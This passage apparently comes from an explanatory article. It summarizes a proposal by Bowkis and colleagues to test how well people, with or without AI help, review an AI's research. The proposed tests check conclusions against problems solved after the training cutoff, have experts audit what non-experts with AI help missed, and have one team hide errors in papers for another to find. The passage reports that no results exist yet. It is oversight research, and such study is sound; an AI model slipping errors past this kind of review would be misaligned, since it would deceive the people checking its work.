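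Bowkis and colleagues suggest creating the same advantage for research. An AI could work on a problem that scientists solved after its training data ended, so that researchers could compare its conclusions with the known result. Alternatively, non-experts could review an AI's work with AI help, and experts could then check what they missed. In a third test, one team would hide errors in a collection of papers and another would try to find them. The paper reports no results from these tests. The tests would measure how often shared errors get past review on questions that somebody can already answer. Those questions may be easier to review than the ones that matter most for a new system.
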